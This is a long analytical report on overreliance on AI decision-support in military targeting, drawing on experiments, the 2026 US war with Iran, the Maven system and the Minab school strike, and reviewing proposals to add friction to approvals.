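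Some of these reversals corrected a mistake, so the reversal rate is not the overreliance rate either. If first answers were as accurate on trials with disagreement as on the rest, the first experiment's figures imply that people abandoned a correct answer 53% of the time and a wrong one 72% of the time. This agrees with Holbrook and colleagues' finding that people were more willing to reverse when they had been wrong. For the second experiment, the same calculation gives 70% and 62%. But the researchers found there too that people were more willing to reverse when they had been wrong, so the assumption of equal accuracy probably fails in that experiment and the 70% is less reliable.

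The participants' decisions to change their answers may have been reasonable. Those who reversed had been about 50% confident in their first answer, while those who held firm had been about 66% confident. In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot as more capable of the task than themselves. Someone who is unsure and believes that her adviser is better should often change her mind. Participants also could not easily have discovered that the robot's advice was random, because it disagreed with the first group in about six trials out of 12, and a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed in about four.

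The robot's appearance mattered little. A physically present humanoid was no more persuasive than one projected on a screen. Online, people reversed their decisions 68% of the time for a talking humanoid and 65% for a machine that displayed its assessment in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing functions might reduce this overreliance, citing the meal-planning experiment. One of their examples is a period of deliberation before the AI gives its recommendation. But their participants had already completed a very similar step, with unlimited time to think before recording an answer and a confidence rating, and reversal rates were still high.

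### Australian cadets who trusted their eyes

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy who, unlike the participants described above, saw the machine's answer before forming their own. The trainees controlled a simulated remote gun and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly soldiers. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels imitating object-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong.

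The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues conclude that cadets relied on what they could see for themselves. They add that telling participants the labels might be wrong could have led some to ignore them.

However, with 81 people, the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the researchers could have failed to detect an effect even if the odds of a correct decision were twice as high with right labels as with wrong ones.

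Trusting their own eyes sometimes led the cadets to the wrong decision. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates imply that in the sharper footage cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when he had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera and they should have held fire. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the same research by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to simple situations where people feel confident in what they see. In the camera clips that confidence was often misplaced, and a correct label could have prevented a wrongful shooting if cadets had heeded it.

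### Israeli personnel who preferred human analysts

The largest military study suggests aversion to AI. In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross report two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting and asked participants to judge proposed strikes. The intelligence about a target came from either an AI system or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

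Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers rather than AI. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, Shereshevsky calls these details "explainable AI" features and credits them with more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the features consisted of three pieces of source data for each strike.

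Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing. He also urges caution because his is a single study with clear limitations. His criticism is fair, but comparing human and machine sources can't rule out overreliance. Suppose an officer approves 90% of mistaken strike proposals from human analysts and 80% of equally mistaken ones from an AI. She trusts the AI less than the analysts but still accepts most of its errors. To measure how often she catches them, an experimenter has to include proposals that she has enough information to recognise as wrong.

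The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to say whether the explanations improved decisions. In the meal-planning experiment, people who saw explanations accepted most of the AI's wrong suggestions. If explanations made Israeli personnel more willing to approve AI-generated strikes, the explanations could have reduced unjustified distrust, useful distrust, or both.

Distrust of a machine's facts may also differ from distrust of its moral judgment. *Black Box Warfare* found the most aversion when approving a strike meant accepting harm to civilians. Similarly, in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said that they had followed the advice blindly, but people seldom describe themselves that way, and Holbrook's participants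 might not have either.

### What the experiments can show about judging first

To measure the effect of a commit-first design, an experiment needs one group that judges before seeing the advice and another that sees the advice first. No experiment described here had both:

| | Judged before seeing advice | Saw advice before judging | Judged without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Everyone | Nobody | In about one round in nine |
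| Kahn and colleagues | Everyone | Nobody | In about one round in nine |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Everyone | Nobody | Nobody |
| Dobos and colleagues | Nobody | Everyone, in the clips with labels | Everyone, in the clips without labels |

*Black Box Warfare* varied the source of the intelligence and how much detail came with it, so its results do not isolate the effect of making a judgment before or after seeing advice.

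Experiments in which everyone judged first can measure how much overreliance remains under a commit-first design, but not how much the design prevented. In Holbrook's first experiment, people gave up about 53% of their correct answers when the robot disagreed. Judging first reduced overreliance only if people who heard the robot before answering would have gone along with more than about 53% of its errors, and the experiment had no such group for comparison.

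Comparing people's first and final answers does not solve this. The fall in accuracy from 72.1% to 53.8% measures the harm that contradictory advice did to people who had already answered. The rounds without advice in the aircraft task don't help either, because participants could not revise their answers. Those rounds measure unaided accuracy, as the first answers already do, but not how many people would have changed their minds after a second look at the aircraft.

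The Australian experiment, by contrast, allows a comparison of decisions made with and without labels. But nobody committed to a decision first, so it can't show whether committing first would have protected cadets from wrong labels or made them even less likely to use correct ones.

The claim that judging first reduces overreliance in targeting rests on evidence from other kinds of decision, because no one has tested it with soldiers. Such a test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could repeat the aircraft task, show half the cadets the algorithm's answer along with the picture and the other half only after they had made their own judgment, and compare how often each half ended up with the wrong answer. Experiments with clinicians have already varied the order in this way.

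### Why the results differ

The studies with the most overreliance used civilians, but it is unclear whether military training explains the pattern. Only one of the targeting experiments gave soldiers and civilians the same task, and there the cadets were also much better at it. Cadets are also a poor stand-in for experienced targeting staff, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. Professional confidence probably plays a part. In a National Intelligence University (2023) study, an AI agent recommended settings for a user interface, and people who considered themselves non-experts were more likely to accept its recommendations when it presented them differently each time. Self-described experts engaged only reluctantly with more sophisticated algorithms, although experienced professionals were more accurate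 with AI agents that gave better explanations.

Time pressure does not explain the differences. Participants in the aircraft task had at most 10 seconds to identify each aircraft, while Holbrook's participants had no time limit, yet overrelied far more. A fair comparison counts only cases where the participant's first answer was right. If cadets and civilians were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11% of cadets' correct answers and 35% of civilians', compared with 53% in Holbrook's first experiment.

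A more likely reason is that the advice was easier to check in some experiments than in others. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the visible parts with the guide, and the Australian cadets could watch the stranger on the screen. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second, so more time to think would have given them no new information. This matches the earlier argument that checking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer. It also suggests that a delay would do little to help an officer who sees a machine's conclusion but can't look at the images or intercepted messages behind it.

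The effect of stakes is harder to interpret, because no participant could hurt anyone. The prospect of killing civilians seems to have made people more cautious about force in general. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. In the Israeli study, high collateral damage also widened the difference between AI and human sources, so caution about force cannot fully explain that result. Neither result shows how high stakes affect a person's ability to tell good advice from bad.

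The machines in these experiments were also less accurate than one a military would knowingly deploy. In both the aircraft task and Holbrook's, the advice was right half the time, no better than chance on a question with two answers. Ignoring it was the best policy, so people who distrusted every machine would have looked well calibrated. A reliable machine could lead people to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A dozen trials with an unfamiliar adviser can't create the habits that form over months of mostly good recommendations. Low overreliance among cadets in a 12-minute survey is therefore weak evidence about officers who have already approved hundreds of targets.

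### Friction for people who already distrust the machine

If soldiers are averse to algorithms, added friction could make their decisions worse. Suppose an officer correctly identifies 77% of aircraft, as the cadets did in practice, and works with a machine that is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 257 of every 1,000 aircraft, and the machine will be right in about 85% of those cases. Suppose she is sceptical but discerning, and when they disagree she accepts half of the machine's correct identifications and a tenth of its wrong ones.

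Suppose a forcing step makes her half as likely to accept the machine's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Out of 1,000 aircraft, she avoids about two mistakes that she would have made by following the machine, but she also rejects about 55 more corrections of her own mistakes. The figures are invented apart from the 77%, and a well-designed step might make her better at telling good advice from bad instead of more sceptical of all advice. But when the machine is accurate and the user is already reluctant to follow it, a forcing step can prevent little overreliance and could lead the user to reject a lot of good advice.

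A commit-first design is particularly risky for users averse to AI, because it gives them an answer to defend. The veterinary radiologists who answered first changed almost nothing after seeing the AI's output, even though they were not known to be averse to AI. For averse users, the Israeli results suggest showing the underlying intelligence instead of adding a delay, provided that the intelligence lets them reject bad recommendations as well as accept good ones.

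In targeting, however, the harm from underreliance depends on what the machine recommends. International humanitarian law, as Shereshevsky explains, permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but does not require them to attack every one. An officer who wrongly rejects a recommendation to strike may lose a military advantage, and sometimes her side may suffer casualties. If she wrongly rejects a warning that an aircraft is civilian, she may kill the people on board, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Adding friction to all machine advice would make both mistakes more likely. If friction applied only to the decision to fire, it would slow attacks proposed by a person or a machine but would not hinder an officer who accepts the machine's advice to hold fire.

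## The speed of US targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

US commanders wanted their targeting software to speed up operations in 2026, and any pause before the decision to fire would work against that. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, called this nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, according to the Bloomberg article *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026).

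### What the target counts measure

The pace fell after the first day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), an AFP report, cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that US forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) gives the Trump administration's total of 11,000 targets as the war entered its 32nd day, while O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the one-month total at 13,000. Both totals work out to between 350 and 435 a day.

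Katrina Manson, who wrote the Bloomberg story and a book on Project Maven, gives a much larger number. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to search drone footage, and it produced the Maven Smart System, the software central to US targeting. Manson said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The news site Hvylya attributes the 5,000 to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency but describes it as the number of targets hit. Manson's description of it as the number Maven could process is far more plausible, because no count of strikes on Iran comes near 5,000 in a day. The figure measures capacity, so it doesn't show how many recommendations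 officers received on any day of the war.

It is also unclear how much of the first day's total depended on AI. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) repeats a Washington Post report that AI helped make that total possible. But Manson, interviewed in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), said that it "doesn't have to be because of AI". A force with enough aircraft, missiles and time to prepare could strike 1,000 targets without AI. Centcom did tell Manson that AI had cut some tasks from days or hours to as little as seconds.

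### The officer who clicked "accept"

Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images and intercepted communications, on a single map. Users can select a possible target, move it into a queue and choose a weapon for it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that people used to do this by moving information between eight or nine systems by hand (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN). Part of the time Maven saves therefore comes from automating clerical work, which doesn't weaken anyone's judgment.

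Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter suggests that judgment can suffer too. The targeter was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it, and began clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, though he could see little of why the system had flagged them. This is the opposite of alert fatigue. But the account can't be used to calculate an overreliance rate without knowing how many of those targets were wrong. It is also one person's experience, and Manson does not place it in the Iran war.

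### "Speed wins"

The emphasis on speed was official policy. On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it, though Hegseth didn't define the word.

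Most of the memorandum is about buying and installing AI quickly. Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". He set no time limit for reviewing a target, so "speed wins" is probably not an order to approve strikes faster.

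One of the strategy's seven priority projects does cover the targeting cycle. It is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project must report every month on how fast it deploys AI and on its "operational cycle-time". Hegseth also ordered measures of usage and "mission impact", which will largely determine future funding, but he didn't ask anyone to measure how often people accept wrong recommendations. Adding a forcing function would lengthen cycle times at once, but its benefit would appear in the monthly reports only if someone counted the mistakes that people caught.

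### The case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want fast decisions. A mobile missile launcher may drive away before anyone approves a strike on it, then fire at troops, ships or a city. Soldiers under attack can't wait while a reviewer writes a justification. In both situations, delaying or rejecting a correct recommendation can get people killed, so underreliance may do as much harm as overreliance. US forces remained in danger nearly nine months into the war, when Iran was still striking at the American military presence in the region and at oil tankers, according to O'Connor.

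Speed mattered for a different reason on the opening day. Planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, officials said in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Because forces that survive the first hours can shoot back, hitting 1,000 targets in one day may protect the attacker's own troops much better than hitting the same 1,000 over a week.

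The general argument goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the loop faster can act again while its opponent is still responding to the previous move. In March, Cooper claimed this advantage for the United States, saying AI tools helped its leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Anyone who accepts Boyd's reasoning will worry about even a short pause if the enemy doesn't pause too.

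Supporters also argue that the software helps people judge better. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Centcom spokesman, told Manson that AI does the initial screening of data, freeing analysts for higher-level analysis and verification. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven from day to day, wanted AI partly because he could not get good records of roadside bombs in earlier wars. Manson told Hendrix that in those wars the United States had enormous firepower but could not always put it in the right place. Better-organised information could prevent mistakes as well as save time.

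Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions." Cooper said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). These statements address the fear that a machine will open fire by itself, but not the concern about overreliance, which also applies to human decision-makers like the artillery targeter.

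Hawkins's argument is a better reply because it concerns what people do with the time they save. If he is right, analysts should have spent longer verifying each target as Maven took over the screening. But planners can also spend the saved time on more targets, and they seem to have done so before the war. Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming first strike shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's objectives, but much of that work now took several minutes.

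### What a 30-second pause would cost

One person deciding on 1,000 targets in sequence over 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, or 17 seconds if there were 5,000. These figures illustrate the volume but don't estimate how long anyone spent on a target, because reviews run in parallel and several specialists may examine the same target at different stages. Planners also prepared the list for 28 February before the strikes began.

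Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in an interview that Democracy Now! broadcast that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks for this war. That is about five minutes per target if the person worked 12 hours a day. Palantir makes Maven, so Sankar had an interest in making the time saved sound large. He was also describing only planning, not the later checks by lawyers and commanders.

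Staffing needs depend on total reviewing time, the number of recommendations multiplied by the time each takes to review. The next table compares the time required for ten-minute reviews with the time added by a 30-second wait, the delay Buçinca and colleagues used in the meal-planning experiment. The ten-minute figure is an assumption for illustration.

| Recommendations per day | Time for each, one reviewer in sequence | Ten-minute review of each | Extra for a 30-second wait |
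|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 288 seconds | 50 reviewer-hours | 2.5 reviewer-hours |
| 500 | 173 seconds | 83 reviewer-hours | 4 reviewer-hours |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 167 reviewer-hours | 8 reviewer-hours |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 833 reviewer-hours | 42 reviewer-hours |

At 1,000 recommendations a day, the 30-second wait would occupy about one extra person for an eight-hour shift, and at 5,000 about five people. A military command could easily staff that. The ten-minute review would take about 21 shifts a day for 1,000 recommendations and 104 for 5,000. NDTV's *Let AI Do It* (2026) describes a goal of identifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour. At that rate, even the 30-second wait would require eight or nine additional people on duty at any moment.

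Without more staff, the wait creates a queue. Suppose 21 reviewers on eight-hour shifts spend ten minutes on each target, which lets them review just over 1,000 a day. Adding 30 seconds to each review reduces that to 960, so if 1,000 targets arrive each day, the backlog grows by 40 a day. One more reviewer would prevent this. Otherwise, an urgent target could wait far longer than 30 seconds unless someone moved it to the front of the queue.

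With enough reviewers, the waits run in parallel, so each strike is delayed by only 30 seconds no matter how many strikes there are. How much the delay matters depends on the target. Suppose a launcher stops for 20 minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. A 30-second delay would let about 2.5% of such launchers escape. If the average stop is two minutes, about 22% would escape. A crew facing an incoming missile may not have 30 seconds. A barracks or command post will still be there after the delay, and planners who need to hit many buildings at once can start their reviews earlier.

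The extra staff time would be justified if the wait prevented even an occasional mistaken strike. If the wait worked as well as the identity check in New York hospitals, which prevented one error per 1.5 hours of doctors' time, the eight reviewer-hours spent on every 1,000 targets would prevent five or six mistakes. A mistaken strike also usually does far more harm than a wrong order that a doctor soon withdraws. But a wait alone might prevent no mistakes if reviewers have nothing to check Maven's conclusion against.

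### Critics at a congressional commission

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). The witness list included Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and three researchers, but nobody speaking for the Pentagon or Palantir (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). The Pentagon and Palantir hold the records that could show how long reviews take and how often reviewers reject a target.

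One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the argument in more detail to O'Connor in November. He said that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and check that the targets are legitimate military ones, so mistakes will follow. He also doubted that speed was winning the war, and thought leaders had confused the pace and number of strikes with military success.

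This second criticism has some support. By July, Cooper had told the White House and the Pentagon that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. A command running out of fixed targets gains little from approving them faster. The case for speed then depends mainly on moving or newly appeared targets, which make up an unknown share of the thousands that US forces struck.

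Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, puts less blame on speed. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He told O'Connor that AI copying existing procedures can repeat such errors faster, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. If Lewis is right, more time will help only when officers use it to question what they have been told.

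### What is known about AI and the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children, though counts differ. The Pentagon's inquiry had been nearly complete for months when officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In a letter on 8 October, members of Congress complained that the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026). The findings were still secret on 26 November.

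Most of what the public knows about AI's part in the strike therefore comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account, in the Los Angeles Times, describes the following sequence:

- US intelligence classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years before the war. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings.
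- An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main database used for targeting.
- The site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day.
- Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.
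- Nobody from Centcom's civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Hegseth's cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, and planners had not involved it.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that the function has caught some anomalies.

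If the officials are right, Minab was a case of overreliance. It also resembles the errors of omission in the flight-simulation study, because staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence would have assumed the intelligence was current when no warning appeared. But the recommendation was wrong because people had left an old label in a database, and the same label could have misled a team working without AI.

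The Pentagon has not disclosed whether an AI model selected or ranked the school, or whether Maven simply passed on the site's classification. It also hasn't said how long anyone spent reviewing the site or whether reviewers could see how old the intelligence was. The New Indian Express rightly cautions that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. Early public debate focused on whether Claude had chosen the school. In *Kill Chain*, Baker (2026) objected in March that this had almost nothing to do with reality, because the targeting ran on Maven. Claude and Maven are less separate than he suggests, since Manson's sources said that Maven was using Claude, but none of the officials has said in a published statement that Claude handled the Minab record.

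The strike is strong evidence against rushing the approval of fixed targets. The school was not going to move, and the United States chose when the war began, so planners could have spent hours checking the site with little military disadvantage. The strike is weaker evidence that a short delay would help. Someone who spent another 30 seconds looking at the words "Revolutionary Guard facility" would have had no better reason to doubt them. A reviewer needed recent satellite images or the analyst's 2019 note to find the mistake.

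Confirming that the target was military would not have prevented some other civilian deaths. On 1 September, an explosion killed five people at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak. According to the Washington Post report that the members of Congress cite, US aircraft had launched six weapons at a nearby communications complex and one missed. Reviewers might have prevented those deaths by considering the homes near the complex.

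### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known claim about rushed approvals comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. One of the six intelligence officers he interviewed said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was a man. Abraham also reported that officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

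The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement that The Guardian published. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. Even if the rules require this, they don't show how long officers spent examining targets during the war, and one officer's estimate doesn't show what was normal. The Israeli experiments in which personnel trusted AI less than human analysts don't settle the dispute, because the participants weren't working through a queue of real targets in wartime.

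If the officer's description is accurate, one person could have approved 1,000 targets in less than six hours, at twenty seconds each. The short review time is alarming, and so is what he was checking. Confirming that a target is a man catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. It can't distinguish a militant from a male civilian with a similar name or phone history, so an officer who spent ten minutes on the same check would have missed the same mistakes.

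## Proposals for adding friction to military targeting systems

Armed forces can largely decide how long an officer must spend on a target and what she has to check. The main US policy, Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that the directive does not require a person to approve every use of force. Its wording deliberately leaves open where and how people exercise judgment. Anna Mysyshyn, who studies AI governance in Ukraine, said at the September hearing in Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Oliverio reports.

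The directive may not cover software like Maven. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it governs weapons, whereas decision-support systems only analyse intelligence and recommend actions. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that a named person is accountable for each engagement and operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. According to Lyngaas, the law currently makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the cycle they may use AI.

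The law of war applies whatever software a force uses. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Which precautions are feasible depends partly on the time available, so the duty to take them supports more checking for planned strikes than for urgent ones. It doesn't prescribe how an interface should prompt that checking.

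Kahn's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) identifies two international texts that mention automation bias directly. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy treats it as a matter for training, and the May 2025 version of a United Nations draft on autonomous weapons calls for mitigating it. In September 2025, 42 countries called that draft a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

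The UN talks moved forward in late 2026 but produced no binding rule. Government experts adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September, their chair told a later UN meeting. The text affirms that complying with international law requires human judgment and control. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that Washington sought flexibility on human judgment. In November, states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

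Even a binding treaty might not apply to targeting software. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) describes weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention, which doesn't include a system that recommends targets to an officer. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reported in July that US senators were taking steps to regulate military AI but that important gaps remained. None of these rules appears to require a specific interface step, such as a wait, a first judgment or a written reason.

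### Questions and grounds for doubt

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the machine without looking at available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. They propose two interface tools, mainly to counter strong bias, though they think both may also reduce weak bias. As an example of the harm, they cite two incidents in the 2003 Iraq war in which US Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The crews had followed the system's threat classification despite noticing that some of its displays were wrong.

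When an officer is strongly biased toward the system's recommendations, showing her more evidence may not be enough, because the system's usual accuracy already gives her a reason to discount it. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this reason is insufficient when lives are at stake. Armed forces keep a person in the process so that someone treats the recommendation as open to challenge, and an officer who relies only on the system's record hasn't judged the case. One objection is that if the machine is right in most disagreements, an officer who trusts herself instead may kill more civilians. Jovchevski and colleagues would still let her follow the machine, provided she has weighed the particular case first.

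Their first tool is the reflection machine, software that questions the operator about a recommendation before she acts on it. Haselager and colleagues proposed it for medicine, where it might ask a doctor why the system made its suggestion, what else could explain the findings, or which unusual feature of the patient the system might have missed. On a targeting screen, it could ask what civilian activity would look the same from the air. It could not approve or block a strike.

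Operators may defer to the reflection machine too. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is small because a question contains no claim that could be right or wrong. That seems too optimistic, since the what-if question in Ghosh's experiment contained no claim either, yet it probably directed people to parts of a flawed plan that were sound. Officers may also learn to type whatever ends the conversation. To prevent this, Jovchevski and colleagues suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on the previous answer, so that a stock phrase would not suffice. They concede that over months the operator and a language model may adapt to each other and settle into shallow exchanges.

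The second tool, the defeater, is a displayed reason to doubt a recommendation. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) distinguish undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to distrust the data behind a recommendation, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence for a different conclusion. For the school in Minab, an undercutting defeater could have been a notice that the site's classification was years old. A rebutting defeater could have shown the 2018 satellite image with the play markings. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias, but the undercutting one would have been easier to build, since software can compare dates without recognising a playground. Neither type helps if the contrary evidence is stored in a system that the targeting software can't search, as the analyst's 2019 note was.

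Too many defeaters would overload officers or teach them to ignore all of them. Jovchevski and colleagues leave the right number to further research.

### An AI that argues the other side

A second AI could argue against each recommendation. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, proposes a "live red team" that continuously tests recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. In British targeting, a legal adviser judges whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser judges whether it would be wise, which has no fixed rule. The article gives the example of an enemy commander who could lawfully be killed but is in secret ceasefire talks that a strike would almost certainly end. A red-team AI could remind the officer of the talks, but she would still have to decide how much they matter.

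An AI critic that objects to every recommendation does not help the officer identify doubtful targets. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 95% of its objections concern sound targets. Suppose instead that it objects only when the case against a target is strong, and does so for 30 of the wrong recommendations and 95 of the right ones. About one objection in four is then justified, which is far better than the hospital alerts, 92% of which proved insignificant. But it raises no objection to the other 20 errors, and reviewers may take that as clearance, as some staff reportedly did when Maven raised no warning about old intelligence.

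The critic must also have different information from the system it criticises. Two models reading the same outdated label will probably agree.

### A visible chain of evidence

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want targeting systems to keep logs and readable traces of their reasoning. An officer could follow the trace before a strike, and investigators could use it afterwards. War on the Rocks cites a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, after which a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators can't do the same for a machine's recommendation if nobody can follow how the machine reached it.

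A trace can mislead if it is a plausible story instead of the actual basis for the recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could require contractors to supply faithful traces and declare where they can't. Links to the original images and intercepts would be safer than traces, because an officer about to approve a strike can check them without trusting the system's explanation.

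Access also has to be quick. In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, warns that officers will tend to approve a target if questioning it takes five clicks and approving it takes one. Talbert also proposes that the person who finds a target should not authorise the strike, and that whoever authorises it should first write one sentence on why the target qualifies now. Talbert accepts that this forced justification can become an empty ritual.

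He also wants the software to hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment. This is only a partial commit-first design, because she would still see the recommendation first. A highlighted building would probably anchor her judgment, much as flags anchored the veterinary radiologists. Hiding the score also has a drawback, because people in Rastogi's experiment rejected more of the AI's wrong answers when they knew its confidence was low. Letting the analyst revise her judgment after seeing the score would keep some of that benefit.

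### Deciding which targets get the friction

Talbert would relax his safeguards for missile defence and keep them for planned strikes, where a mistake could be illegal or escalate a war. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the delay for operational need, or lengthen it where many civilians live nearby, the effects are hard to reverse or the type of target is ambiguous. The delay would not apply to systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells.

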